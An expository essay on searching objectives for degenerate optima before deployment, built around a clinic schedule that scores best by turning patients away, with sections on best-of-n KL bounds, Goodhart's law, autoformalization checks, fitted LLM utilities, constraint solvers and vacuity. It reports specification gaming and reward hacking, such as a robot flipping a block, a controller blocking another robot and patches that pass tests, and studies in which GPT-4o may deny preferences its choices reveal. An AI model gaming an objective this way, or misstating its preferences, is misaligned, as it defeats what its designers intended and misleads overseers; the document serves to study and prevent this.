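# Searching for degenerate optima of formal and learned objectives before deployment

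## What it means to search an objective for harmful optima

Many automated systems decide what to do by scoring possible outcomes and picking the one that scores best. The scoring rule is the system's objective. It may be a formula, such as one that calculates the fuel used on a delivery route. It may also be a grader, which is a program, test suite or model that scores an agent's work, or a reward model, which is a neural network that developers train on human or AI judgements to score new outputs. The objective computes a proxy score, which stands in for what people care about, the intended value. The intended value is how good an outcome is by the standards the objective's designers had in mind. People use a proxy because the intended value is hard or impractical to compute.

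An objective can seem harmless and still give its best scores to harmful outcomes. This can happen even when a system states its goal truthfully and people find the goal acceptable, because the danger may appear only in the outcomes that satisfy the goal best. A degenerate optimum is an outcome that scores at or near the best on the objective but is worthless or harmful by the intended value. One way to look for degenerate optima is an audit search, in which somebody runs an optimizer, a constraint solver or an adversarial process against the objective before any system pursues it, then inspects the highest-scoring outcomes.

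Thinking hard about an objective can miss its harmful optima. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this usually happens. A programmer considers the options that come to mind, sees that the best-scoring one is pleasant, and concludes that a machine maximising the score will choose it. But the machine chooses from a larger set, which includes an option with a higher score and far less value. His example is a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected that a device which encrypts long, regular strings of digits and then reveals the key would yield much more compression. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers an explicitly psychological explanation, that people look for options they consider normal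 and good, so they never examine the strange bad ones.

A machine's ability to understand what people meant does not fix a badly specified objective. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses this for a machine with the goal of making people smile. The machine may well understand that its programmers wanted happiness, but its goal is still to make people smile.

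### A clinic that minimises waiting

Suppose a clinic aims to minimize the average waiting time of the patients it treats. One doctor has four patients, all present at time 0, who need 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes of treatment. A patient's wait runs from time 0 until the doctor starts treating them.

A search that may only reorder the patients has 24 schedules to try. Longest first is the worst of them, with an average wait of 65 minutes. Shortest first is the best: the waits are 0, 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and the average is 25. Anyone who inspects that result sees a sensible clinic. Now let the search leave patients untreated as well. There are 64 schedules that treat at least one patient, and the best of them look like this:

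| Patients treated | Best schedule (minutes of treatment) | Waits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 20, 30, 60 | 0, 10, 30, 60 | 25 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 0, 10, 30 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 10, 20 | 0, 10 | 5 |
| 1 | any one patient | 0 | 0 |

The optimum is to treat one person and send three away. The average includes only treated patients, so the doctor can remove a patient's wait from the sum without penalty by dropping that patient. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the general pattern compression, in which an evaluator maps many different behaviours to the same score, leaving blind spots where the score stays high while real usefulness falls. Here the score does not depend on how many people are treated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* formally models this kind of omission, in which the objective covers only some of the features that people value.

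The weaker search tried every ordering and correctly reported the best one, but it covered only 24 of the 64 schedules that the clinic's objective scores.

### The audit loop

An audit usually takes more than one search. The auditor runs an audit search on an objective and gets a candidate, the highest-scoring outcome found. Someone then has to judge whether the candidate is harmful. The score can't settle this, because the candidate scores highly whether or not it is harmful. If it is judged harmful, the designers repair the objective and the auditor searches again.

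In the clinic example, the search first returns the schedule that treats one patient. If the managers then require the doctor to treat at least three, the search returns a schedule with an average wait of 13.3 minutes that leaves out the patient who needs an hour, quite possibly the sickest of the four. If they require all four treatments, it returns the harmless schedule, with an average wait of 25 minutes, as long as it cannot change anything else. If it can also shorten appointments, it can give each patient one minute, for waits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes and an average of 1.5. Yudkowsky expects that when one bad option is penalised, the next-highest scorer will often be a similar one that still isn't nice.

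The new search therefore has to run against the repaired objective from scratch, since it is not enough to check that the old exploit no longer scores well. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) distinguishes an optimizer adapting to a fixed evaluator from a process in which people repair the evaluator after each exploit and later optimization responds to the repair. In an audit loop, operators deliberately run the second process before anything depends on the outcome.

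### How hard has the search looked?

Search strength is how far a search can push the proxy score. It depends on the search's budget, its method and the range of outcomes it can reach. Two numbers are often used to measure it.

The simpler one is a sample count. In best-of-n sampling, a model or other random process produces n outputs and the searcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In the clinic example, if the searcher draws schedules uniformly at random from the 64, each draw has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a degenerate optimum, because four of the schedules treat a single patient. Ten draws find one about 48% of the time, and a hundred draws about 99.8% of the time. If the searcher draws only from the 24 schedules that treat everybody, it will never find one, however large n is.

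The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of outputs from where it started. If p is the starting distribution and q is the distribution after optimization, the divergence is the average of log(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the divergence as a measure of how much optimization someone has done, and gives the example of a searcher who keeps drawing samples until one lands in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that subset's starting probability. For the clinic's four worst schedules, that probability is 1/16, so the divergence is log 16, or 2.77 nats.

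A formula connects the two measures. For best-of-n sampling,

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Bound on the KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 |

Each thousandfold increase in samples adds about seven nats, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to go far. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its outputs) typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

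Much of the literature stated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their smallest example has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the searcher draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely produce a repeat, which may be true of long texts. A million draws from the clinic's 64 schedules must repeat many times, and they give a bound of 12.82 nats but an actual divergence of 2.77. An auditor who quotes the bound as the distance covered may therefore greatly overstate the search.

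Wahi provides a small case in which every quantity is computable. There are five possible outputs, a to e, with starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The proxy scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so it is roughly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Best-of-n sampling against this proxy gives:

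| n | Bound (nats) | Actual KL (nats) | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.35 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the optimizer more than doubles the true value, so an auditor who stopped there would report a good objective. With a hundred, the true value is slightly lower than with no optimization, even though the proxy score has kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this kind for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second, fixed reward model (the "gold" reward) in place of the intended value.

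Distance from the starting distribution does not by itself measure danger. Wahi also tries a proxy that overrates output a, which makes up half the starting distribution and has no true value. Best-of-n then makes things worse as it concentrates on a, though the total distance is only 0.69 nats. In the clinic example, too, the harmful outcome is closer than the harmless one. Starting from 64 equally likely schedules, putting all the probability on the four harmful ones takes 2.77 nats, while putting it on the one harmless schedule, shortest first with everyone treated, takes 4.16. A sample count or a KL figure therefore has to come with a description of the starting distribution and of what the search could reach. The search method matters too, because a given optimizer will not find every behaviour that a class of models can represent.

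### Goodhart's law and its forerunners

The general worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The most commonly quoted version, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both are called Goodhart's law.

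*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms and ties its importance to how much optimizing power is directed at the proxy. The two that matter most here are regressional and extremal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with picking basketball players by height alone. Height and skill correlate imperfectly, so the tallest candidate will usually disappoint a little. In the extremal kind, optimization leaves the range where the correlation held and behaviour changes sharply, which makes this kind harder to anticipate. The clinic's failure looks extremal, because a lower average means less waiting among schedules that treat everyone, but not once schedules can drop patients.

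Goodhart's law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error, and optimization as discarding every outcome that scores below a rising threshold. This can end in four ways. The proxy may stay informative while the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the average goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. If goal and error follow independent bell curves and the goal has three times the variance of the error, the expected goal rises with the threshold, at about three quarters of its value. For one error distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, the expected goal shrinks towards zero. When that distribution's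 shape parameter is 3, each doubling of the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Which case applies depends on how the error behaves at extreme scores, where ordinary testing collects hardly any data.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had applied the worry to machines fifteen years before Goodhart. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to wage war from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory, and so might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. He wrote that people would have to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we ...". He wanted this certainty in advance because a fast machine may finish an irrevocable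 action before anyone has the information to stop it, which remains the best argument for searching an objective before deployment.

Since then, real cases have appeared, though most are small. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 of them, and defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it kept circling through the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. Designers generally discovered these problems by training an agent and watching it, which amounts to an unplanned audit search.

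Krakovna and colleagues make two further observations that complicate a planned search. They know of no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a welcome discovery such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. They also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm's solutions may stay closer to what the designer wanted.

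The value of an audit search then depends on whether it can find the harmful optima of a realistic objective, whose outcomes can't all be listed in a table like the clinic's 64 schedules. It also depends on what we can infer from the result about a stronger optimizer, one with a bigger budget, a better method or more freedom to act. Finding a harmful optimum at least proves that it exists. A null result, where the search ends without finding one, is much harder to interpret. In the clinic, a complete search of 24 schedules found no harmful ones because they were all among the other 40.

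## Turning a stated goal into an objective that can be searched

An optimizer cannot work directly from a goal stated in words, such as "keep waits short". A search needs a representation of the possible outcomes, which lists the variables that describe an outcome and the values each may take. It also needs a scoring rule that turns those values into a number, and a model of which outcomes the system's actions can bring about. The auditor chooses all three, and each choice affects which degenerate optima the search can find.

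The clinic search could only reorder patients, so it missed the harmful schedules, which left some patients out. Adding a yes-or-no variable for whether each patient is scheduled lets the search consider those schedules. But a "no" doesn't record whether the patient recovered at home or ended up in hospital, so the search treats the two cases alike.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Suppose the clinic averages the waits of all four patients and assigns a fixed wait to anyone the doctor never sees. Values of 120 and 50 minutes both look reasonable. At 120 minutes, the best schedule treats everybody, for an average wait of 25 minutes. At 50 minutes, the best schedule drops the patient who needs an hour, for an average of 22.5 minutes. The switch comes at 60 minutes, which is how long that patient would have waited if treated.

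The outcomes the clinic can reach depend on which actions the model allows. Suppose the clinic's software starts the clock when the receptionist checks a patient in. If the model lets the receptionist delay check-in until the doctor is free, the lowest recorded average wait with every patient treated falls from 25 minutes to zero, but patients still stand in the corridor just as long as before.

### Translating the goal into a formula

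People can write the formula themselves or have a language model do it (autoformalization). Either way, someone has to check that the formula means the same thing as the original words. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Because natural language is ambiguous, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) asks only for a faithful translation, not the authoritative one. For example, "keep waits short" doesn't specify how many minutes to count for a patient who is never treated.

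Automatic checks catch only some translation errors. A formula can compile and still mean the wrong thing, so *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and matches the original's meaning. Searching for counterexamples exposes false statements, but *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that it can't expose a true statement that differs from the intended one. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) accepts a model's translation only if a proof assistant can derive it from a human-written translation and vice versa, but an auditor with a new goal has no human-written translation to compare against.

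*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models notice a bad translation. Its opening example is a request to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, much as the clinic's score leaves out the number of people treated. A solver asked for the shortest output that meets this specification would immediately return the empty list.

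The test set has 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text, in four formal languages. Some pairs match, and others contain a planted discrepancy. In Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, all 182 mismatched pairs pass verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts and asked whether they agreed, scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. The score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected, so random guessing would score about 50.

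A two-step procedure raised the scores to between 87.9 and 93.1. One model describes the formal text in plain English without being given the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. Amster and colleagues attribute the gain to the blind first step, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward finding sorting in the formula. Better instructions explain part of the improvement, since the single-step judge gained three to five points when given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. When the strongest model tested was the judge, a variant of the two-step method that also gave the judge the formal text had almost no advantage over the single-step judge with that list.

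Even the two-step method missed about one unfaithful pair in 18 in Dafny and one in nine in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and an optimizer needs only one such gap. These rates come from planted errors in textbook programs and competition problems, so they don't measure how often a model's own translations are wrong. I expect a goal such as patient welfare to be harder, because its meaning depends so much on context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around that dependence, with 460 items and 4,982 links between phrases in the informal and formal versions. Each link is judged under explicitly stated assumptions. A phrase-by-phrase check shows an auditor which part of the goal went missing.

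### Fitting an objective to a system's own choices

Some systems have no written objective to translate. An auditor can instead ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a scoring function to the answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. It used 500 outcomes described in short sentences, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the study asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times.

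They then gave each outcome x a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary, the utility is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%. The fitting procedure picks the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

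The fit was good and improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied trade-offs that no developer had written down. GPT-4o's choices implied exchanging roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

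A function fitted to 500 outcomes can score only those 500. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations as it reads the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the direct fit. An audit search could use a probe to score any outcome that can be described, but the highest-scoring descriptions may be very different from those the probe was trained on.

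One of several reasons to doubt that the fitted function captures a stable objective is that the forced choice may create some of the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o on a five-point scale that included "No preference", and the model chose that option every time. On a four-point scale without it, the unequal valuations returned. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always answering "A", or always "B", so averaging over both orders of the options gives a 50–50 split. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. This explains how a forced choice can register indifference, but not why a ranking of nationalities appears under one format and disappears under another. However, the "No preference" answers could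 equally come from a trained habit of declining such comparisons.

A model's utilities can also depend on the task it is doing. The original utilities barely changed when the questions were translated, reworded or surrounded by software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) instead asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. In the school-essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death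 could occur, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

I think *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports the most serious problem for a search. The paper takes seven versions of an outcome, each with more of the feature that makes it desirable, and compares every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should choose stronger versions at least as often as weaker ones, so a curve showing how often it chooses each version should never fall. This held for 41.3% of GPT-5.4's curves, or 58.6% when it could reason first. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole curve. Still, an optimizer works by strengthening whatever raises the score, and these results suggest that a model's choices often don't consistently follow increases in a desirable feature.

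A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may still not describe what the model works towards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that if their essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Texts written for a high-utility outcome beat those written for a low-utility one in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Directly urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

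A model used in place of a person has a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found persistent inconsistencies that no single set of dollar values could reproduce.

The broad ordering, with nuclear war near the bottom, seems fairly dependable, but the exact trade-offs don't. An auditor who finds a disturbing optimum in a fitted function should repeat the questions in other settings and ask the system about the outcome directly before concluding that the system would pursue it.

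### Working out what went wrong

When a search returns a bad outcome, the fault may lie in the goal, in its formalization, or in the world model, which describes what the system's actions lead to. It helps to distinguish these faults because each needs a different repair. Whether the outcome is bad is a separate judgement.

One way to test whether the goal or its encoding is at fault is to encode the same goal again. The clinic's stated goal was to minimise the average wait of the patients it treats. If a second person encodes this from scratch, using start times instead of an ordering, treating only one patient is still optimal. The goal is at fault because it leaves out the patients who are sent away. If the managers had instead asked for short waits for everyone who comes in, a faithful second encoding would count all four patients, and a large enough penalty for each untreated patient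 would remove the bad optimum. In that case, the first encoding would be at fault. The test is less informative when the encodings agree, since two people, or two copies of one language model, may leave out the same thing.

If the system has its own understanding of the goal, as a language model can but a scheduling formula can't, the auditor can also describe the outcome and ask the system whether it satisfies that goal. If the system answers truthfully, a yes suggests that the problem is in the goal itself, and a no suggests that it is in how the goal was encoded.

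To test the world model, the auditor keeps the goal and the encoding fixed and checks whether the plan would really produce the predicted outcome, using a second model, a small trial or someone who knows the field. For example, if the schedule that gives every patient one minute depends on the world model's assumption that a minute completes an hour's treatment, any doctor can dismiss the finding. If the model assumes only that the doctor can end an appointment early, the schedule is achievable, and the encoding needs a variable for whether the treatment worked. These checks can't catch a harmful outcome that the world model wrongly rules out, because the search won't find it. The auditor then has to widen the model and search again.

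These tests take much less work when the system is honest, because the auditor can ask whether sending three patients away satisfies its goal instead of inferring the answer from its behaviour. But the auditor has to think of the question, and the search is useful partly because it finds outcomes that nobody had thought to ask about. An honest system may also not know that a plan would hurt someone, or may be wrong about its own preferences. GPT-4o may not be lying when it denies valuing one nationality above another, even if its forced choices show a ranking.

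### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that the clinic's software always prints a valid timetable, but it couldn't prove that no patient comes to harm.

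Unlike an ordinary score, the specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. For example, shortest first meets the specification "everybody starts treatment within an hour", and the system then gains nothing by pushing further. The verifier can be anything from informal testing, through automated tools that generate inputs to fool the system, to a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and think that strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space it hasn't covered. A proof covers every case in the model, unlike a search that samples outcomes. It still carries over any mistake in the specification, as the 182 defective Dafny pairs show, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification built on proxies is open to Goodhart's law.

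Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in response to the objection that the real world is too complex to model accurately enough. Their own example of a medical diagnosis system calls for a model of the human body. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

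The last reply seems right to me, but the others are weaker. The bound on ε has to hold in the situations that the optimized plan brings about, and an optimizer may steer towards those where the model's errors make the plan look better than it is. Even if a powerful AI can predict the world, auditors may still lack a model they can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours and verifying the plan against each one, with stronger models for engineered parts than for people. In the clinic, the timetable is easy to model, but the harm depends on what happens to the patients who were sent home.

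## Solvers and synthesis tools on written specifications

A clinic's timetable involves few enough decisions that a computer can prove answers to questions about it. The usual tool is a constraint solver, which takes variables, the values each may have, and constraints that must all hold. It returns either an assignment, which gives every variable a value that fits the constraints, or a proof that no assignment exists. If the user also supplies a way to score assignments, many solvers can return the best one with an optimality certificate, a proof that no other assignment scores better.

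*SMarTplan* (2018), a paper on planning for factories, describes how a common type of solver, the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, works. One part treats each arithmetical statement, such as "the second patient starts after minute 10", as a symbol that is either true or false, and looks for a combination of these values that satisfies the logical constraints. Another part checks whether the arithmetic allows that combination. If it doesn't, the solver adds the reason for the conflict to its constraints, which rules out every other combination with the same conflict. When no combinations are left, the solver has proved that there is no solution. *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories* (Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli, 2024) describes how to extend this to problems where the solution must also be optimal for an objective. The simplest method is to find any solution, require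 a strictly better score, and repeat until the solver proves that no better solution exists.

Solvers can give these answers for problems much larger than a timetable. Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka (2025), in *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem*, used a solver to design reforms of the Dutch income tax, modelling 15 tax rules and 13,500 simulated taxpayers. They set limits on how much any household could lose, on the tax rate on an extra euro of income, and on the change in government revenue. Of 92 combinations of limits, the solver found a proven optimum for 71 and proved the other 21 impossible. It can also identify which constraints conflict. In one impossible case, the conflict was between the set of income floors for 22 households, a 55% cap on the tax rate on extra income, and the limit on lost revenue. Dropping any one of the three made a reform possible.

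### The clinic as constraints

To encode the clinic, give each patient i a yes-or-no variable for whether the doctor treats them and a start time sᵢ. Their treatment lengths dᵢ are 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. Three constraints describe a valid schedule:

- No treatment starts before time 0, so sᵢ ≥ 0.
- For any two treated patients, one finishes before the other starts: sᵢ + dᵢ ≤ sⱼ or sⱼ + dⱼ ≤ sᵢ. This settles the order.
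- The doctor treats at least one patient.

A treated patient's wait wᵢ is sᵢ, and an untreated patient's wᵢ is 0. The score is the sum of the wᵢ divided by n, the number treated. Dividing by a variable is awkward for many solvers, so the encoder can ask instead whether some schedule has an average of at most a, for a fixed number a. That condition is just

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≤ a·n.

The solver returns the familiar optimum, in which the doctor treats one patient and the average wait is 0. Its optimality is easy to prove because no start time is negative, so no average can be below 0. If the managers add the constraint that the doctor treats everyone, the solver returns the shortest-first schedule and proves that no average below 25 minutes is possible.

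The registration time can also be a variable, rᵢ, between 0 and sᵢ for each patient, which makes the wait sᵢ − rᵢ. As in the earlier case of delayed check-in, every recorded wait falls to zero. The order of treatment then no longer affects the score, so longest first ties with shortest first, although it keeps people in the corridor 40 minutes longer on average. If the encoder forgets to require that registration comes before treatment, waits can be negative and the solver reports that the score has no lower limit. This result is useful to an auditor because it usually means a constraint is missing.

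Missing limits also occur in serious models. Verhagen and colleagues give a small example with 1,000 taxpayers. Everyone earning under €70,000 must gain at least 5% in net income, everyone else may lose up to 10%, and the solver minimises lost revenue. The model doesn't prevent the loss from falling below zero, so the solver raises the top tax rates to 64% and collects more than the current system does.

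### Naming a harm, or listing the optima

An auditor who already suspects a harm H can ask a solver whether any outcome scores at least t while H holds. In the clinic, where low scores are good, the query might be "the average wait is at most 25 minutes and the doctor doesn't treat the patient who needs an hour". The solver immediately finds such a schedule. This method works only if someone has already thought of H.

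If the auditor had worried about long waits instead and asked for a case where the average wait is at most 25 minutes but somebody waits over two hours, the solver would prove that no such case exists. With that average, the four patients' waits would total at most 100 minutes. The proof is correct, but it doesn't account for the patients who were sent away.

A solver can also answer "impossible" because of a mistake in the encoding. If two constraints contradict each other, it will report every harm as impossible. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which applies solvers to financial law, therefore first checks that the encoded statutes are consistent. It then adds the facts of a case and the claim that no penalty applies, and treats a proof of impossibility as proof of a violation. An auditor can run the same consistency check by solving the constraints once without H, to make sure that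 some outcome satisfies them.

The alternative is to ask for a list of structurally different optima, which doesn't require anyone to name a harm. The auditor gets this list with blocking clauses, which are constraints that exclude solutions already found. If the solver first returns the schedule that treats only the 10-minute patient, the blocking clause is

not (treated₁ and not treated₂ and not treated₃ and not treated₄).

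The solver then has to return a different set of patients. Repeating this until nothing is left produces all 15 sets, from the best score to the worst:

| Patients treated (minutes of treatment) | Best average wait |
|---|---|
| Any one patient (4 sets) | 0 |
| 10 and any one other (3 sets) | 5 |
| 20 and 30, or 20 and 60 | 10 |
| 10, 20 and 30, or 10, 20 and 60 | 13.3 |
| 30 and 60 | 15 |
| 10, 30 and 60 | 16.7 |
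| 20, 30 and 60 | 23.3 |
| All four | 25 |

The only set that includes everyone comes last in the list. Anyone reading the list would notice the problem, even if they had never considered that the clinic might turn people away.

The clause has to contain the right variables. If it excluded exact start times, the solver could keep returning essentially the same schedule by delaying a treatment by a second. With 20 patients there are more than a million possible sets of patients, so the auditor would have to block something coarser, such as the number of patients treated. Someone still has to decide which differences between solutions matter, though this takes less foresight than naming H.

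### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Reactive synthesis builds a controller, a program that continually responds to its environment, directly from a written specification. The specification typically states that if the environment meets an assumption A, the system will achieve a guarantee G. Designers include A because few controllers can succeed in every environment. But an if–then statement is also true when the "if" part is false, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making A fail.

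Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this with a robot in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls force all traffic between the rows through the middle column. The robot has to keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners forever. The specification assumes that a second robot will keep returning to the other two corners, so the second robot can't block the middle forever. The intended controller waits for the other robot to pass and then goes through.

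The synthesis tool slugs produced a different controller. It waits until the second robot has gone up, moves the first robot into the lower left corner and leaves it there. The second robot can then never return to that corner. This makes the assumption false, so the specification holds even though the first robot never reaches the upper left.

Majumdar and colleagues then enlarged the maze and compared the standard algorithm with a new one that rules out blocking:

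| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Algorithm that rules out blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The standard algorithm returned a blocking controller every time. These controllers are small because parking a robot takes very little planning. When the second robot could move two cells per turn and jump over the first, blocking became impossible, and the standard algorithm's controller for the largest maze grew from 397 states to 4,938. In this case, at least, the degenerate solution was also simpler, so even a search limited to small controllers could have found it.

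The new algorithm requires that the second robot still have some way to meet the assumption, whatever has happened so far. The repair had to go into the algorithm because the original specification describes what happens in a single run, so no added line could express a requirement about what else could have happened. The repair is incomplete. If the second robot needed to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right, the repaired controller might still block it, because the controller leaves only one route open.

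### Specifications that hold for trivial reasons

Engineers had met a version of this problem in model checking, where a program checks whether a system meets a formal requirement. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) warns that a successful check doesn't guarantee the system meets the intended requirement. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying computer chips, gives the standard example. The requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system that never sends a request. It then holds vacuously, which means part of it has no effect on whether it is true.

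A vacuity check tests for such parts by changing the requirement and checking whether it still holds. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a version that replaces one condition with "false". If the requirement still holds, that condition wasn't needed. For the chip, "every request is followed by something impossible" still holds if there are no requests. For the maze, "if the other robot keeps reaching its corners, then something impossible happens" holds under the blocking controller, so a vacuity check would detect this case.

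The check is practical when each condition appears only once in the requirement, because it takes roughly one ordinary verification run per condition. According to *LASA*, the problem is co-NP-complete for one widely used logic when a condition appears several times, so no known method is fast in every case.

Vacuity checks also miss many degenerate solutions. In the earlier sorting example, the specification only requires the output to be in increasing order. An empty list meets it vacuously because it has no neighbouring items to compare, so the check flags it. A program that always returns the list 1, 2 also meets the specification, but the check passes because there are items to compare, even though the program ignores its input. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checking is standard in commercial model checkers but has no equivalent for the hand-written tests that decide whether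 an AI agent has finished its work.

### Patches that pass the tests

A test suite is a specification written as examples. Automatic program repair searches for a change to a faulty program that makes it pass every test, so it can find incorrect programs that the suite accepts. Researchers distinguish a plausible patch, which passes all the given tests, from a correct one. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that people have to check correctness manually because no complete specification of the intended behaviour exists.

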